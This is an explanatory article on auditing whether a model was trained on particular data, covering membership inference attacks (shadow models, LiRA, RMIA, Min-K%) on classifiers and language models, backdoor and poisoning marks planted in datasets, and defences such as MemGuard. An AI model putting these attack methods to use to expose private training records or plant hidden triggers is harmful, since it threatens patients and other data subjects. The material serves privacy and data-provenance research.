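# Detecting training-data misuse with membership inference, data poisoning and backdoors

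## What training leaves behind and what a proof of misuse requires

Training-data auditing tests whether a developer used particular data to train a machine learning model. Developers seldom disclose all the text, images or recordings they train on, so a person or organisation whose data may have been used can usually examine only the finished model. Computer security researchers developed most of the methods as attacks. Membership inference tests whether a single record was in the training set. Data poisoning changes what a model learns by changing its training data, and a backdoor is a hidden response that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern. A data owner can use all of these to gather evidence that a developer trained on private or protected data without permission.

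A hospital might give a software vendor access to patient records so that the vendor can provide a service, and later suspect that the vendor also fine-tuned a model on them. Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller, specialised collection of data. The hospital has its own copy of the records, but it can only send the model questions and read the replies. *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, 2026) describes a lawsuit over a similar dispute, brought against Dayton Children's Hospital. The plaintiffs allege that a tool for transcribing consultations sent recordings to the servers of its maker, Abridge, which used them to improve its products. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations.

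A trained model contains no list of its training data. Zhu, Han and Yang (2025) treat this as the core difficulty in *HoneyImage*, a method for protecting image collections, because an owner who can only query a model has to infer from its behaviour what data it was trained on. Whether the owner can do this depends on how training changes the model.

### Loss, memorisation and generalisation

Training consists of lowering a number called the loss. A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11. For a passage of $L$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_L$ the average loss is

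$$-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}).$$

Training processes the examples in batches. After each batch, it adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss on that batch. Only members of the training set get these adjustments, so their loss tends to end up lower than the loss on comparable non-members.

Low loss on a text does little to prove that a model trained on it, because a good model also predicts many texts that were never in its training set. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) give the example of a training text that states the value of 2 to the power of 100. A model that can do arithmetic will produce the right digits whether or not it trained on that text. They distinguish generalisation, which is what the model has learned about the process that produces the data,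 from unintended memorisation, which is what it holds about the specific dataset. They measure unintended memorisation as the number of bits the trained model saves in encoding a record, beyond those a reference model of the general distribution already saves.

For models that assign labels, *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) uses a definition of memorisation closer to what an auditor wants to know. An example's memorisation value is the probability that a model labels it correctly after training with it, minus the probability after training without it. If models label an X-ray correctly 90% of the time when trained with it and 20% of the time when trained without it, the value is 0.7. Feldman and Zhang estimated these values for the photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, by training 2,000 models on random subsets. About 32% of the examples had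 a value of 0.3 or more. Examples with high values were a mixture of atypical pictures, outliers and mislabelled pictures.

Memorisation of this sort is useful to the developer. When Feldman and Zhang removed the memorised third of ImageNet, accuracy on new images fell by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 when they removed a random third. This fits the theory in Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019). According to the theory, real data have a long tail of rare cases, which a model can get right only by memorising the few examples it has, and there is no way to know in advance which unusual examples will be useful. Suppressing memorisation therefore reduces accuracy. The theory also suggests that a hospital's best evidence lies in its unusual records, since a model could predict a routine note about a sore throat without having trained on it.

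Morris and colleagues trained language models on random strings, which leave nothing to generalise from, and found that memorisation levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. With real text, once the data exceeded that capacity, the models memorised less of each example and generalised more. One current model they mention has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store roughly one bit for every 500 tokens. From scaling experiments on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, they predict that most modern language models train on too much data for reliable membership inference on the average datapoint. That prediction applies to pretraining, when a developer first trains a model on a vast general corpus. The hospital's suspicion is about fine-tuning, where the dataset is much smaller and the developer may go through it several times.

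### From attack to audit

In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a record and uses the model's behaviour to decide whether it is a member of the training set. The attack harms privacy. For example, if the training set consists of records of patients at a psychiatric clinic, learning that a person's record is a member reveals that the person was a patient there.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training examples, before or during training, so that the model makes errors or learns behaviour its developer did not intend. A backdoor attack is a narrower form of poisoning that trains the model to give a planted response when an input contains a pattern the attacker chose, called the trigger, and to behave normally otherwise.

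Each attack works because training data change a model in ways an outsider can observe, and data owners can use those changes to detect misuse. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that membership inference began as a privacy attack and now increasingly serves as forensic evidence in disputes over copyright and provenance. Backdoors also began as attacks and are now used to gather evidence. *Dataset Ownership in the Era of Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes schemes in which owners poison their own dataset before release and later check whether a suspect model reacts to the trigger, since a model not trained on the dataset would have no particular reason to react.

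A data owner can thus use the attacker's signal as evidence. An attacker learns something by guessing membership correctly 60% of the time, but a hospital that publicly accuses a vendor has to know how often its test gives a positive result for vendors who did nothing wrong. Using the signal as evidence also leaves the privacy risk in place. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (2026) acknowledges that the mechanisms behind its own audit may also expose private data, and in general both attackers and data owners can use any improvement in a membership test.

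### What the auditor can change and what the auditor can see

Audits can be passive or active. In a passive audit, the owner releases the data unchanged and later looks for the ordinary effects of training. In an active audit, the owner alters the data before release so that a model trained on them will carry a recognisable sign. *SoK* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 27 papers on the subject, calls the two kinds non-intrusive and intrusive. *RepoMark* (2025), which concerns computer code, describes active methods as a pair of algorithms, one that embeds marks in the data and one that tests a model for them.

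The choice between marks and passive tests often depends on whether the owner starts to worry about misuse before or after others get the data. According to *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of protective uses of attack techniques, marks suit an owner who deliberately releases or licenses a dataset. For images that others have already scraped from the web, the owner can only run a passive test, which supports a more probabilistic claim. The hospital in the example handed over unmarked records, so it has to rely on a passive audit for those, but it could mark any records it shares later. According to Zhu and colleagues, passive tests leave the data intact but have high error rates, while backdoor marks are easier to detect in a model but can degrade the data for authorized users.

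Access to the model matters as much. With black-box access, the auditor sees only outputs, such as a reply or a predicted label. Grey-box access adds the probabilities behind the output, from which the auditor can compute the loss on a record directly. White-box access adds the model's parameters and internal workings. Most of the methods in the survey by Du and colleagues need only black-box access, which is the realistic case for an outsider, though they report that white-box access lets an auditor extract information more accurately. The meaning of these terms varies between papers. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) describes its setting as black-box, but its method requires the probability of every token, which a hospital that can read only replies would not have.

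### An audit as a hypothesis test

An audit has to turn a difference in the model's behaviour into a statement about the chance of error, usually with a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the developer did not use the data, and the auditor rejects it only if the model's behaviour would be surprising were it true. The hypothesis also has to specify which data it covers. *AudioTrace* (2026), an audit for models that process sound, distinguishes evidence that a developer used a collection from evidence that the training set included one individual's recording. The second, narrower claim is the one that matters to a single patient.

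Suppose the vendor's model does expose its probabilities, and the hospital wants to test one record. It also has 99 similar records that the vendor cannot have used, perhaps because staff wrote them after the model came out. It computes a score for all 100, with a higher score for a better fit. Niu and colleagues define the p-value from the rank of the disputed record:

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{99 + 1},$$

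where $k$ is the number of known non-members that score at least as high. If none does, the p-value is 0.01. If three do, it is 0.04. With 99 comparison records no result can fall below 0.01, however extreme the score, so a stricter test needs more non-members.

If the hospital decides beforehand to reject the null hypothesis only at a p-value of 0.01, its false positive rate (FPR) is at most 1%. This holds if the disputed record is interchangeable with the 99 when the vendor has not used it, which is hard to ensure in practice. The true positive rate (TPR), or power, is the share of real members that the test identifies at the same threshold. Niu and colleagues measured it for a case much like the hospital's. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on 89,732 medical questions and answers. After two passes through the data, their test identified 53% of the members at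 an FPR of 1%. For scientific papers in the pretraining data of another model, Pythia-6.9B, it identified 15.6%. They suggest that repeated exposure during fine-tuning accounts for the difference. The medical result required access to the model before fine-tuning and a set of records already known to be members or non-members, which a hostile vendor might refuse to provide.

Suppose the hospital tests 1,000 records at that threshold. If the vendor used none of them, about 10 will test positive by chance. If the vendor used all of them and the power is 53%, about 530 will. But if the vendor used only 10, the hospital should expect about 5 correct positives and 10 false ones, so most of the records it flags will be ones the vendor did not use, even though each has a p-value of 0.01 or less. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the vendor did not use the record.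 The probability that the vendor did not use the record is different, because it also depends on how plausible the use was before the test.

The right threshold depends on which kind of error does more harm. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) reports power at a false positive rate as low as 0.1%, for cases where a false accusation does serious damage. It adds a separate measure for cases where a miss is worse, such as a copyright owner's search for every work a developer may have taken. An owner might sensibly use a loose threshold to screen works and a strict one before making an accusation, provided that the second test uses fresh evidence.

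### What an audit should achieve

A proof of misuse needs statistical power, which is hardest to achieve for owners of small datasets. *RepoMark* points out that a code repository may contain only a few files, so any backdoor the owner plants makes up a tiny share of the training data and has only a weak effect on the model.

A known FPR matters at least as much because, as Du and colleagues observe, a false positive in a legal setting means naming an innocent developer as an infringer. *Anonymity Unveiled* (2024) criticises an earlier evaluation for counting false positives by comparing a mark absent from training with one that was present. The absent mark loses that comparison, so the method appears to produce no false positives. The proper comparison is between two absent marks. Active audits have an advantage here if the owner draws the mark at random. In one image-marking scheme that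 Du and colleagues review, the mark is a random direction in the space of image features, and its similarity to a classifier that wasn't trained on the marked images follows a known distribution. The auditor can therefore calculate the p-value without finding comparable non-members.

An audit should also do little harm to the data. Li and colleagues warn that backdoor marks are designed to teach a model to make errors, that wrongly labelled examples can lower its accuracy, and that a third party who discovers the trigger can use it to manipulate the model. This would be a serious objection to marking medical images, because the hospital's legitimate research partners would train on the same marked files.

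The signal also has to survive ordinary processing. Developers crop and flip images, remove duplicates, add noise and fine-tune again, usually without an audit in mind. Du and colleagues tested several kinds of audit on image classifiers under such conditions, including differentially private training, which limits how much any one record can change the model. Backdoor marks with a fixed target label still worked in every case they tried, even when private training severely damaged the model's performance. But these marks are also among the easiest for a developer to notice and filter out, because the labels are visibly wrong. Marks that keep the correct labels and aim at no particular response are stealthier but less effective, and no method in the survey combines the stealth of one kind with the effectiveness of the other.

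The last requirement is resistance to false claims, which protects the developer from the data owner. An owner who can try many scores or candidate marks after querying the model will eventually find one that looks incriminating. The guarantees that Niu and colleagues prove therefore hold only if the scoring rule is fixed before the comparison with non-members. The same risk is also a reason to deposit a secret mark with a third party before release. Attackers can also manipulate the data itself. Liu and colleagues cite work in which attackers used specially crafted poisons to make a membership test return whichever verdict they wanted.

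### What a positive result leaves open

Even a sound test may establish less than the owner wants to claim. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned language models on news articles and tested articles that were not in the training set but had near-copies in it. A test with its threshold set for an FPR of 1% labelled 99.7% of these absent articles as members. The test correctly detected that the model had trained on similar content, but it could not show that the developer had used that exact text. The hospital has the same problem if a patient's letter is also in the files of a clinic that did give permission. A negative result does not clear the developer either, because the record may have been in the training set but left too faint a signal. *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) makes this point about image generators.

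*idSCD* (2026), a white-box audit, says its results should be treated as statistical evidence of use rather than definitive proof, especially in legal settings. Testing a model also can't show whether the use was unlawful, because a licensed copy of a record and a stolen one have the same effect on the loss. In the Dayton case, the plaintiffs allege that the hospital did not properly obtain parents' consent, which has to be judged from forms and conversations. Stempniak (2026), in *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says*, reports a case in which nobody had to test a model. Weill Cornell Medicine, a medical school in New York, found through its own investigation that unnamed individuals had entered patient information into AI tools for machine-learning processing. This violated its privacy policies because the patients had not given permission.

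## Membership inference: testing whether one record was used in training

A membership inference attack computes a score for a record from a model's output and predicts "member" if the score passes a threshold. The main difficulty is that some records are easier to predict than others. Attacks differ mostly in how they correct for this, and the better corrections require more computation.

### Shadow models

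Researchers had earlier studied whether published summary statistics reveal that one person's data were in the pool behind them. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, carried the question over to classifiers, models that assign a record to one of several classes. A classifier returns a probability for each class, and these probabilities tend to look different for members and non-members. An outsider can't learn the difference from the target model itself, because its training set is secret. Shokri and colleagues therefore trained imitations of the target on data of their own. They called these shadow models, and later researchers often call them reference models. The attack has four steps:

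1. The attacker gathers data that resemble the target's training set and draws several training sets from them.
2. The attacker trains a shadow model on each, using the same algorithm or the same commercial service that produced the target.
3. The attacker queries each shadow model with its own training records and with an equal number of records it has never seen, and labels the outputs "in" and "out".
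4. The attacker trains a further classifier, the attack model, to predict the label from the output. Each class gets its own attack model, since typical outputs vary from class to class.

To test a disputed record, the attacker queries the target and passes the output to the attack model for that record's class.

Shokri and colleagues attacked models that Google's and Amazon's commercial services had trained on 10,000 shoppers' purchase records. They tested equal numbers of members and non-members, so random guessing would be right half the time. Median accuracy was 94% against Google's model and 74% against Amazon's. Accuracy against Google's model was still 90% when the shadow models were trained on synthetic records instead of real data. The synthetic records were found by searching for inputs that the target classified confidently. The attack on Amazon's model identified nearly every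 member, but only 74% of the records it flagged were members. It must therefore have flagged about a third of the non-members too, which is far too many to support an accusation.

Another test used hospital-stay records released by the state of Texas, which included diagnoses, injuries and the patient's age and gender. A Google-trained model learned from 10,000 of the records to predict which of 100 common procedures a patient had undergone. The attack used ten shadow models. For half of the procedures, more than 70% of the records it flagged as members were members, and for over 20 procedures, more than 85% were. The target model predicted the correct procedure for 66% of its training records and 51% of new ones. Such a gap is the usual sign of overfitting, in which a model fits its training data better than other data from the same source. Shokri and colleagues regard overfitting as a common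 cause of membership leaks, though not the only one.

### The loss threshold and the trouble with accuracy

*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom et al., 2017) showed that overfitting is enough to make a model vulnerable to membership inference. Its attack predicts that a record was in the training data whenever the model's loss on that record falls below a fixed threshold. This takes much less computation than an attack that trains shadow models.

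*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) tests this rule on a model that sorts the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes. The rule was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which it rates as the most likely members. Among the 1% with the highest loss, it was right every time. A high loss is therefore good evidence that the model did not train on an image, but a low loss is almost no evidence that it did.

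Average accuracy hides this difference. Carlini and colleagues compared two hypothetical attacks with the same accuracy. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about each user. Only the first could support a claim about a particular user. They therefore argued that researchers should report the TPR at a very low FPR, such as 0.1%, and this has become a standard measure.

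Many papers also report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC shows whether a signal exists, but it is a poor guide to how far one can trust a positive result, because it averages the TPR over every FPR, including rates too high for an audit.

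### The likelihood-ratio attack

A single threshold fails because it holds every record to the same standard. The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues proposed, sets a standard for each record. The auditor trains many reference models on random subsets of similar data, so that half of them include the disputed record and half do not. For each model the auditor takes the probability $p$ that it gives to the record's correct label and converts it to

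$$\phi = \log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

because this quantity roughly follows a normal distribution, while the probability and the loss do not. The auditor then fits one normal distribution to the scores from models trained with the record and another to the scores from models trained without it. The attack compares how well each explains the score $\phi_{\text{obs}}$ of the target model:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi_{\text{obs}};\ \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(\phi_{\text{obs}};\ \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}.$$

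Suppose a hospital tests an X-ray. Reference models trained with it have a mean score of 4, which corresponds to a probability of 98% for the right diagnosis. Models trained without it have a mean of 2, or 88%. Both standard deviations are 1, and the vendor's model scores 4.5. Then

$$\Lambda = \frac{e^{-(4.5-4)^2/2}}{e^{-(4.5-2)^2/2}} = e^{3} \approx 20.$$

The score is about 20 times more likely if the vendor trained on the X-ray than if it did not. For an easier X-ray, with means of 7 and 5, the same score of 4.5 gives a ratio of $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05, which is evidence against membership. A loss threshold would give the same result for both images.

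A likelihood ratio of 20 multiplies the auditor's prior odds by 20, and the auditor still has to choose a cut-off that gives an acceptable false positive rate.

Training models on each disputed record takes a lot of compute, so Carlini and colleagues also describe an offline version that uses only models trained without the record. The auditor estimates how often such models would score as high as the target does. In the first example, the score is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, which happens about 0.6% of the time. This is close to the p-value an audit needs, provided the reference models behave as the vendor's model would have without the record. At an FPR of 0.1%, the offline version's TPR was at most a fifth lower than the full attack's.

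Carlini and colleagues compared LiRA with earlier attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They used 256 reference models and their own implementations of the older methods.

| Attack | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | TPR at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-10 | TPR at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shadow models, after Shokri and colleagues | 59.6% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
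| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 27.6% |

LiRA is only slightly more accurate than the loss threshold, but it finds members at an error rate where the loss threshold finds none, though it still misses most of them. How many it finds depends heavily on the target model. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports a strong relationship between LiRA's success and the ratio of a model's loss on new data to its loss on training data. The same paper describes black-box attacks as nearly as effective as white-box ones, because the final loss on a record is the strongest single predictor of membership. If so, an auditor who can obtain probabilities would gain little from also seeing the parameters.

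### RMIA, a cheaper relative

Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, reduced the number of reference models by making fuller use of ordinary data. Their attack, RMIA, first measures how much better the target fits a record $x$ than reference models do on average:

$$r(x) = \frac{\Pr(x \mid \text{target})}{\text{average of } \Pr(x \mid \text{reference model})}.$$

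It then computes the same ratio for many records $z$ from the general population. The score of $x$ is the fraction of these records for which $r(x)/r(z)$ is at least $\gamma$, a constant of 1 or more.

If the vendor's model gives an X-ray's correct diagnosis a probability of 0.9 and the reference models average 0.6, the ratio is 1.5. If 970 of 1,000 other X-rays have a lower ratio, the score is 0.97 with $\gamma$ set to 1. An auditor who requires a score of at least 0.95 should expect an FPR of about 5%. The procedure resembles ranking a disputed record among known non-members, but dividing by the reference models' average first removes much of the difference in difficulty between records.

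With a single reference model on CIFAR-100, RMIA's AUC was at least 25% higher than LiRA's. The advantage shrinks as more reference models are used, and LiRA worked better when researchers later tried both attacks on pretrained language models. According to *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026), the main obstacle to routine audits is still having to retrain even one model under conditions like the target's.

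### Scores for language models

When the target is a large language model, training even one reference model can be too expensive, so researchers devised scores that need only the target. Most of these scores use the probability the target assigns to each token and therefore require grey-box access.

The oldest score is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Low perplexity suggests membership, but repetitive or formulaic text also tends to have low perplexity. The zlib score corrects for this by dividing the loss by the text's compressed size, measured with the standard program zlib. Repetitive text compresses well, so it needs a lower loss for the score to suggest membership.

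*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Min-K%, which averages the log-probabilities of only the K% least probable tokens. In a ten-token sentence from a clinical note, a model might give eight tokens a probability of 0.8 each, a rare drug name 0.05 and an unusual dose 0.01. The average loss (negative log-probability) over all ten tokens is 0.94. With K set to 20, the score uses only the drug name and the dose, whose average loss is 3.8. If training on the note raised their probabilities to 0.2 and 0.1, the average over all ten tokens would fall by 0.37 and the Min-K% average by 1.84.

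*Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that Min-K% tends to label unseen text as training data if the text consists of common words. A refinement, Min-K%++, adjusts each token's score for the spread of probabilities over the whole vocabulary at that position. Closed models do not normally provide these probabilities. Another approach subtracts the loss of a different language model as a makeshift reference.

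The paper that introduced Min-K% reported a 7.4% improvement in AUC over the best earlier method. But its benchmark compared old Wikipedia articles with new ones, so differences in date could be mistaken for evidence of membership.

### What the attacks find in pretraining data

Early results on fairer comparisons were poor. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested five attacks on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and were trained on a public corpus called the Pile. For the largest model and the corpus as a whole, the AUC was 0.51 for the loss, 0.52 for Min-K% and 0.56 for the comparison with another model. Computer code was easier to detect, with an AUC of 0.69 for the zlib score.

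Two years later, *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the result. Wang and colleagues took copies of the Pythia models from partway through training and compared texts the models had already seen with texts they had yet to see. Developers shuffle their data before training, so both sets of texts came from the same distribution. None of the six attacks tested had an AUC significantly above 0.5 on any model, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The standard errors were about 0.013, so the experiment could have missed a very small effect.

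These failures could mean either that the scores were too crude or that pretraining left hardly any signal to find. To separate the two explanations, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models and ran LiRA on language models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, 2025). They trained each target model for one pass through its data, with 20 training tokens per parameter. Using 128 reference models, LiRA reached an AUC of 0.699 on a model with 85 million parameters and 0.689 on one with 302 million, but only 0.553 on the largest. The cruder attacks had therefore missed a real signal, though not a strong one. Doubling the number of reference models to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%.

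Results for individual texts were also unstable. Many members had about an even chance of detection, and the order of the training data could change the result. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be members of one model's training set, 287 were not. Hayes and colleagues could not get the model to reproduce the 713 real members with any meaningful probability. They estimate that even the easiest would take about 230,000 attempts. An auditor should therefore not expect the model to be able to reproduce a text that tests positive.

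Developers now often use far more than 20 tokens per parameter, which might weaken the signal further. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) studied a model closer to current practice, OLMo 2 1B, which has 1 billion parameters and trained on 4 trillion tokens. Its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published the training data and their order. Banaei and colleagues repeated mid-training, a later stage that covers another 50 billion tokens, and inserted one document, chosen at random, from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents. The institute's model served as a near-perfect reference because it had trained on the same data in the same order, apart from the insertions.

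For documents new to the model, a single exposure made each token about 2% more probable on average, relative to the document's partner. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs. A LiRA-style comparison with the near-perfect reference gave an AUC of 0.767 but identified only 3.8% of members at an FPR of 1%. Allowing for the noise in each document's score raised this to 8.8%. No outsider would have such a reference. Using a model trained by the same recipe with the data in a different order as the reference gave an AUC of 0.745, and using the published model from just before mid-training gave 0.603. Scores that used no reference had AUCs below 0.57.

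Detection rates varied widely by document type. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each source, the basic comparison identified 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange at an FPR of 1%, but only 5.5% of scientific papers. These rates depend on the near-perfect reference and on having non-members from the same source. Pooling many documents gave much stronger evidence than any single document, and dataset inference is based on this result.

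*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 attacks on larger models, the OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It matched members and non-members for vocabulary and, where possible, for date and quality. The zlib score, one of the oldest attacks, reached the best average AUC, 0.68, without any labelled examples. On pretraining data alone, it averaged 0.59. The average AUC across attacks that needed no labelled examples rose from 0.56 on the smallest model to 0.60 at 13 billion parameters and then barely changed, so size alone may not make detection much easier.

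GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, was an exception. The zlib score reached an AUC of 0.99 on it for the 32-billion-parameter model. Mathematical text from the web was no easier to detect than other text. Repetition does not explain the difference, since web pages that appeared nine times on average were harder to detect than a curated set of mathematics problems that appeared 1.5 times.

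In the two OLMo studies, Banaei and colleagues found that Min-K%++ did better than Min-K%, but Shi and colleagues found that it did clearly worse. This disagreement is a practical reason for an auditor to choose one score before testing.

### Why one record leaves so little trace

Pretraining usually makes about one pass, or epoch, through the data. Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model once through a dataset and another twice through half of it, so that both processed the same number of tokens. The attack's AUC was 0.620 after one epoch and 0.744 after two. However, the TPR at very low FPRs, which matters most for an audit, did not improve significantly.

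Banaei and colleagues found a clearer gain when they inserted scientific papers several times. The effect on a paper's probability grew almost in proportion to the number of copies. At an FPR of 1%, the share of papers they could identify rose from 6% with one copy to 14% with two, 41% with four and 79% with eight. These percentages are rough because each level had only about 100 pairs, so one or two non-members determined the threshold.

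Corpus size matters because later training partly overwrites the effects of earlier training. Documents that Banaei and colleagues inserted early in mid-training kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end, compared with 82% for those inserted last. The early documents had a larger initial effect because the model's parameters were changing in larger steps, and this nearly offset their greater loss. Further training to make the model follow instructions erased much less, leaving 89% of the average effect. Turning a model into a chatbot may therefore leave intact most of the evidence that it was trained on disputed documents.

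Near-duplicates blur the distinction between members and non-members. Duan and colleagues found that, on average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in unseen Wikipedia articles and 41% of those in unseen biomedical papers also occurred in the Pile. A model may therefore have trained on large parts of a text without having trained on the text itself. Overlap can't fully explain why membership is hard to detect, though, because membership was easiest to detect in code, which had the highest overlap, at 77%.

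Replacing one random token in a member text made the loss threshold classify it as a non-member every time, because an out-of-place word raises the loss by itself. But in Liu and colleagues' experiments on news articles, nearly all natural near-copies tested positive for membership.

Training on one document can affect a model's predictions on another, even when the two share little wording. In the OLMo 2 experiment, scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues did not insert into the training data gained 0.042 in log-probability per token, because the model had trained on other papers of the same kind. Inserting a paper added only 0.023 more. An auditor who measured the total gain would mostly be detecting whether the model had trained on similar papers.

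### Fine-tuned models

The conditions that make a record hard to detect in pretraining often do not apply to fine-tuning. Duan and colleagues point out that earlier successes against language models mostly involved more than ten epochs of training. The medical fine-tuning experiment by Niu and colleagues fits this pattern. After two epochs, their test detected a far larger share of members than Banaei and colleagues did with two copies of a scientific paper, although the models, data and tests all differ.

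Even when a model trains on each record many times, a membership test may confidently identify few of them. Carlini and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model for 20 epochs on about half a million sentences from Wikipedia. LiRA distinguished members from non-members with 66% accuracy, but identified only 1.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A single sentence contains few tokens for an auditor to test, so a hospital would do better to test whole clinical notes.

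Fine-tuning also makes a good reference model easier to build. If the vendor started from a public model, the hospital can compare the vendor's model with it. This comparison is weak, like the one with the published OLMo 2 model, because the public model was not trained on the vendor's other medical data either. The hospital could improve the comparison by fine-tuning the public model on similar notes, leaving out the disputed ones.

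*Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) takes this further by returning to the learned attack of Shokri and colleagues. When a model's fine-tuning dataset is known, texts can be labelled as members or non-members. A classifier can learn from these labelled texts how training changes token probabilities, without new shadow models for each target. A hospital would still have to measure the classifier's FPR on records like its own before relying on it.

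It would also need the vendor to reveal token probabilities. Shi and colleagues tested two attacks that work by prompting the model, and both had an average AUC of 0.49.

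## Defences against membership inference and their cost to an audit

Some vendors' models return only text, which withholds the probabilities that most membership tests need. Other developers alter the probabilities before returning them, or train the model so that members and non-members look more alike. Researchers designed many of these defences to protect the people whose records are in the training set, but the defences also reduce the power of an audit. Some hardly reduce it at all, while others set an upper limit on the power of any test.

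### Altering the confidence scores

The probabilities that a classifier returns are often called its confidence scores. In the attack by Shokri and colleagues, a second classifier predicts membership from them. *MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) exploits a weakness of that second classifier, which is that small, carefully chosen changes to its input can mislead it. The defence changes the scores before the user sees them, so the developer does not have to retrain the model. It works as follows:

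1. The defender trains its own attack classifier, because it can't know which one an attacker will use. A change that misleads one such classifier is likely to mislead others.
2. For each query, the defender looks for the smallest change to the scores that makes its attack classifier give a membership probability of 0.5. The scores must still add up to 1, and the top class must stay the same.
3. The defender applies the change with a probability that keeps the average distortion within a budget. Otherwise it returns the true scores.
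4. The random choice depends on the query itself, so the same query always gets the same answer. Without this step, an attacker could repeat a query and work out which answer was the true one.

Suppose a model gives three diagnoses the scores 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, and the smallest suitable change turns them into 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The distortion is the sum of the absolute changes, 0.54. If the average distortion is limited to 0.27, the defender applies the change with probability one half. The defender aims for a membership probability of 0.5 rather than a wrong answer, because an attacker who knew about the defence could reverse a guess that was reliably wrong.

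Without the defence, the best attack that Jia and colleagues tried on a model of people's location check-ins was right 81.1% of the time. When they allowed an average distortion of about 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 2, the accuracy of every attack fell to 50%, the same as random guessing.

Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, found that MemGuard offered much less protection than Jia and colleagues had reported. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence and replaced the attack classifier with simple thresholds, one per class. On the Texas hospital records, attack accuracy against MemGuard was 74.2%, compared with the reported 50.3%. The defence still helped a little, since the best attack on the undefended model reached 79.4%.

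Most of what remained came from the predicted label, which MemGuard never changes. The hospital model was right about nearly 100% of its training records but only 52% of new ones. An attacker who guesses "member" whenever the prediction is correct has an accuracy of

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{training accuracy} - \text{test accuracy}}{2} \approx \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1.00 - 0.52}{2} = 0.74.$$

An auditor could not base an accusation on this rule, because it would also flag the 52% of non-members that the model classifies correctly.

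### Inferring membership from labels alone

In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) extracted more information from the labels by querying the model many times about each record. The attacker alters the record slightly, queries again and notes whether the label changes. If the label stays the same through many alterations, the record probably lies far from the model's decision boundary, where its prediction switches from one class to another.

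For a simple linear classifier with two classes, this distance contains the same information as the confidence score. If the model gives the record's class a probability $p$ and its parameters form a vector $w$, the distance is

$$\frac{1}{\lVert w\rVert}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Choquette-Choo and colleagues expected deep networks to behave similarly. In experiments on synthetic data, Jalalzai, Leluc and colleagues (*Membership Inference Attacks via Adversarial Examples*, 2022) found that classifiers had sharp peaks of confidence around training examples. An attacker should therefore have to move a member further than a non-member before the label changes, which would help explain why the method works.

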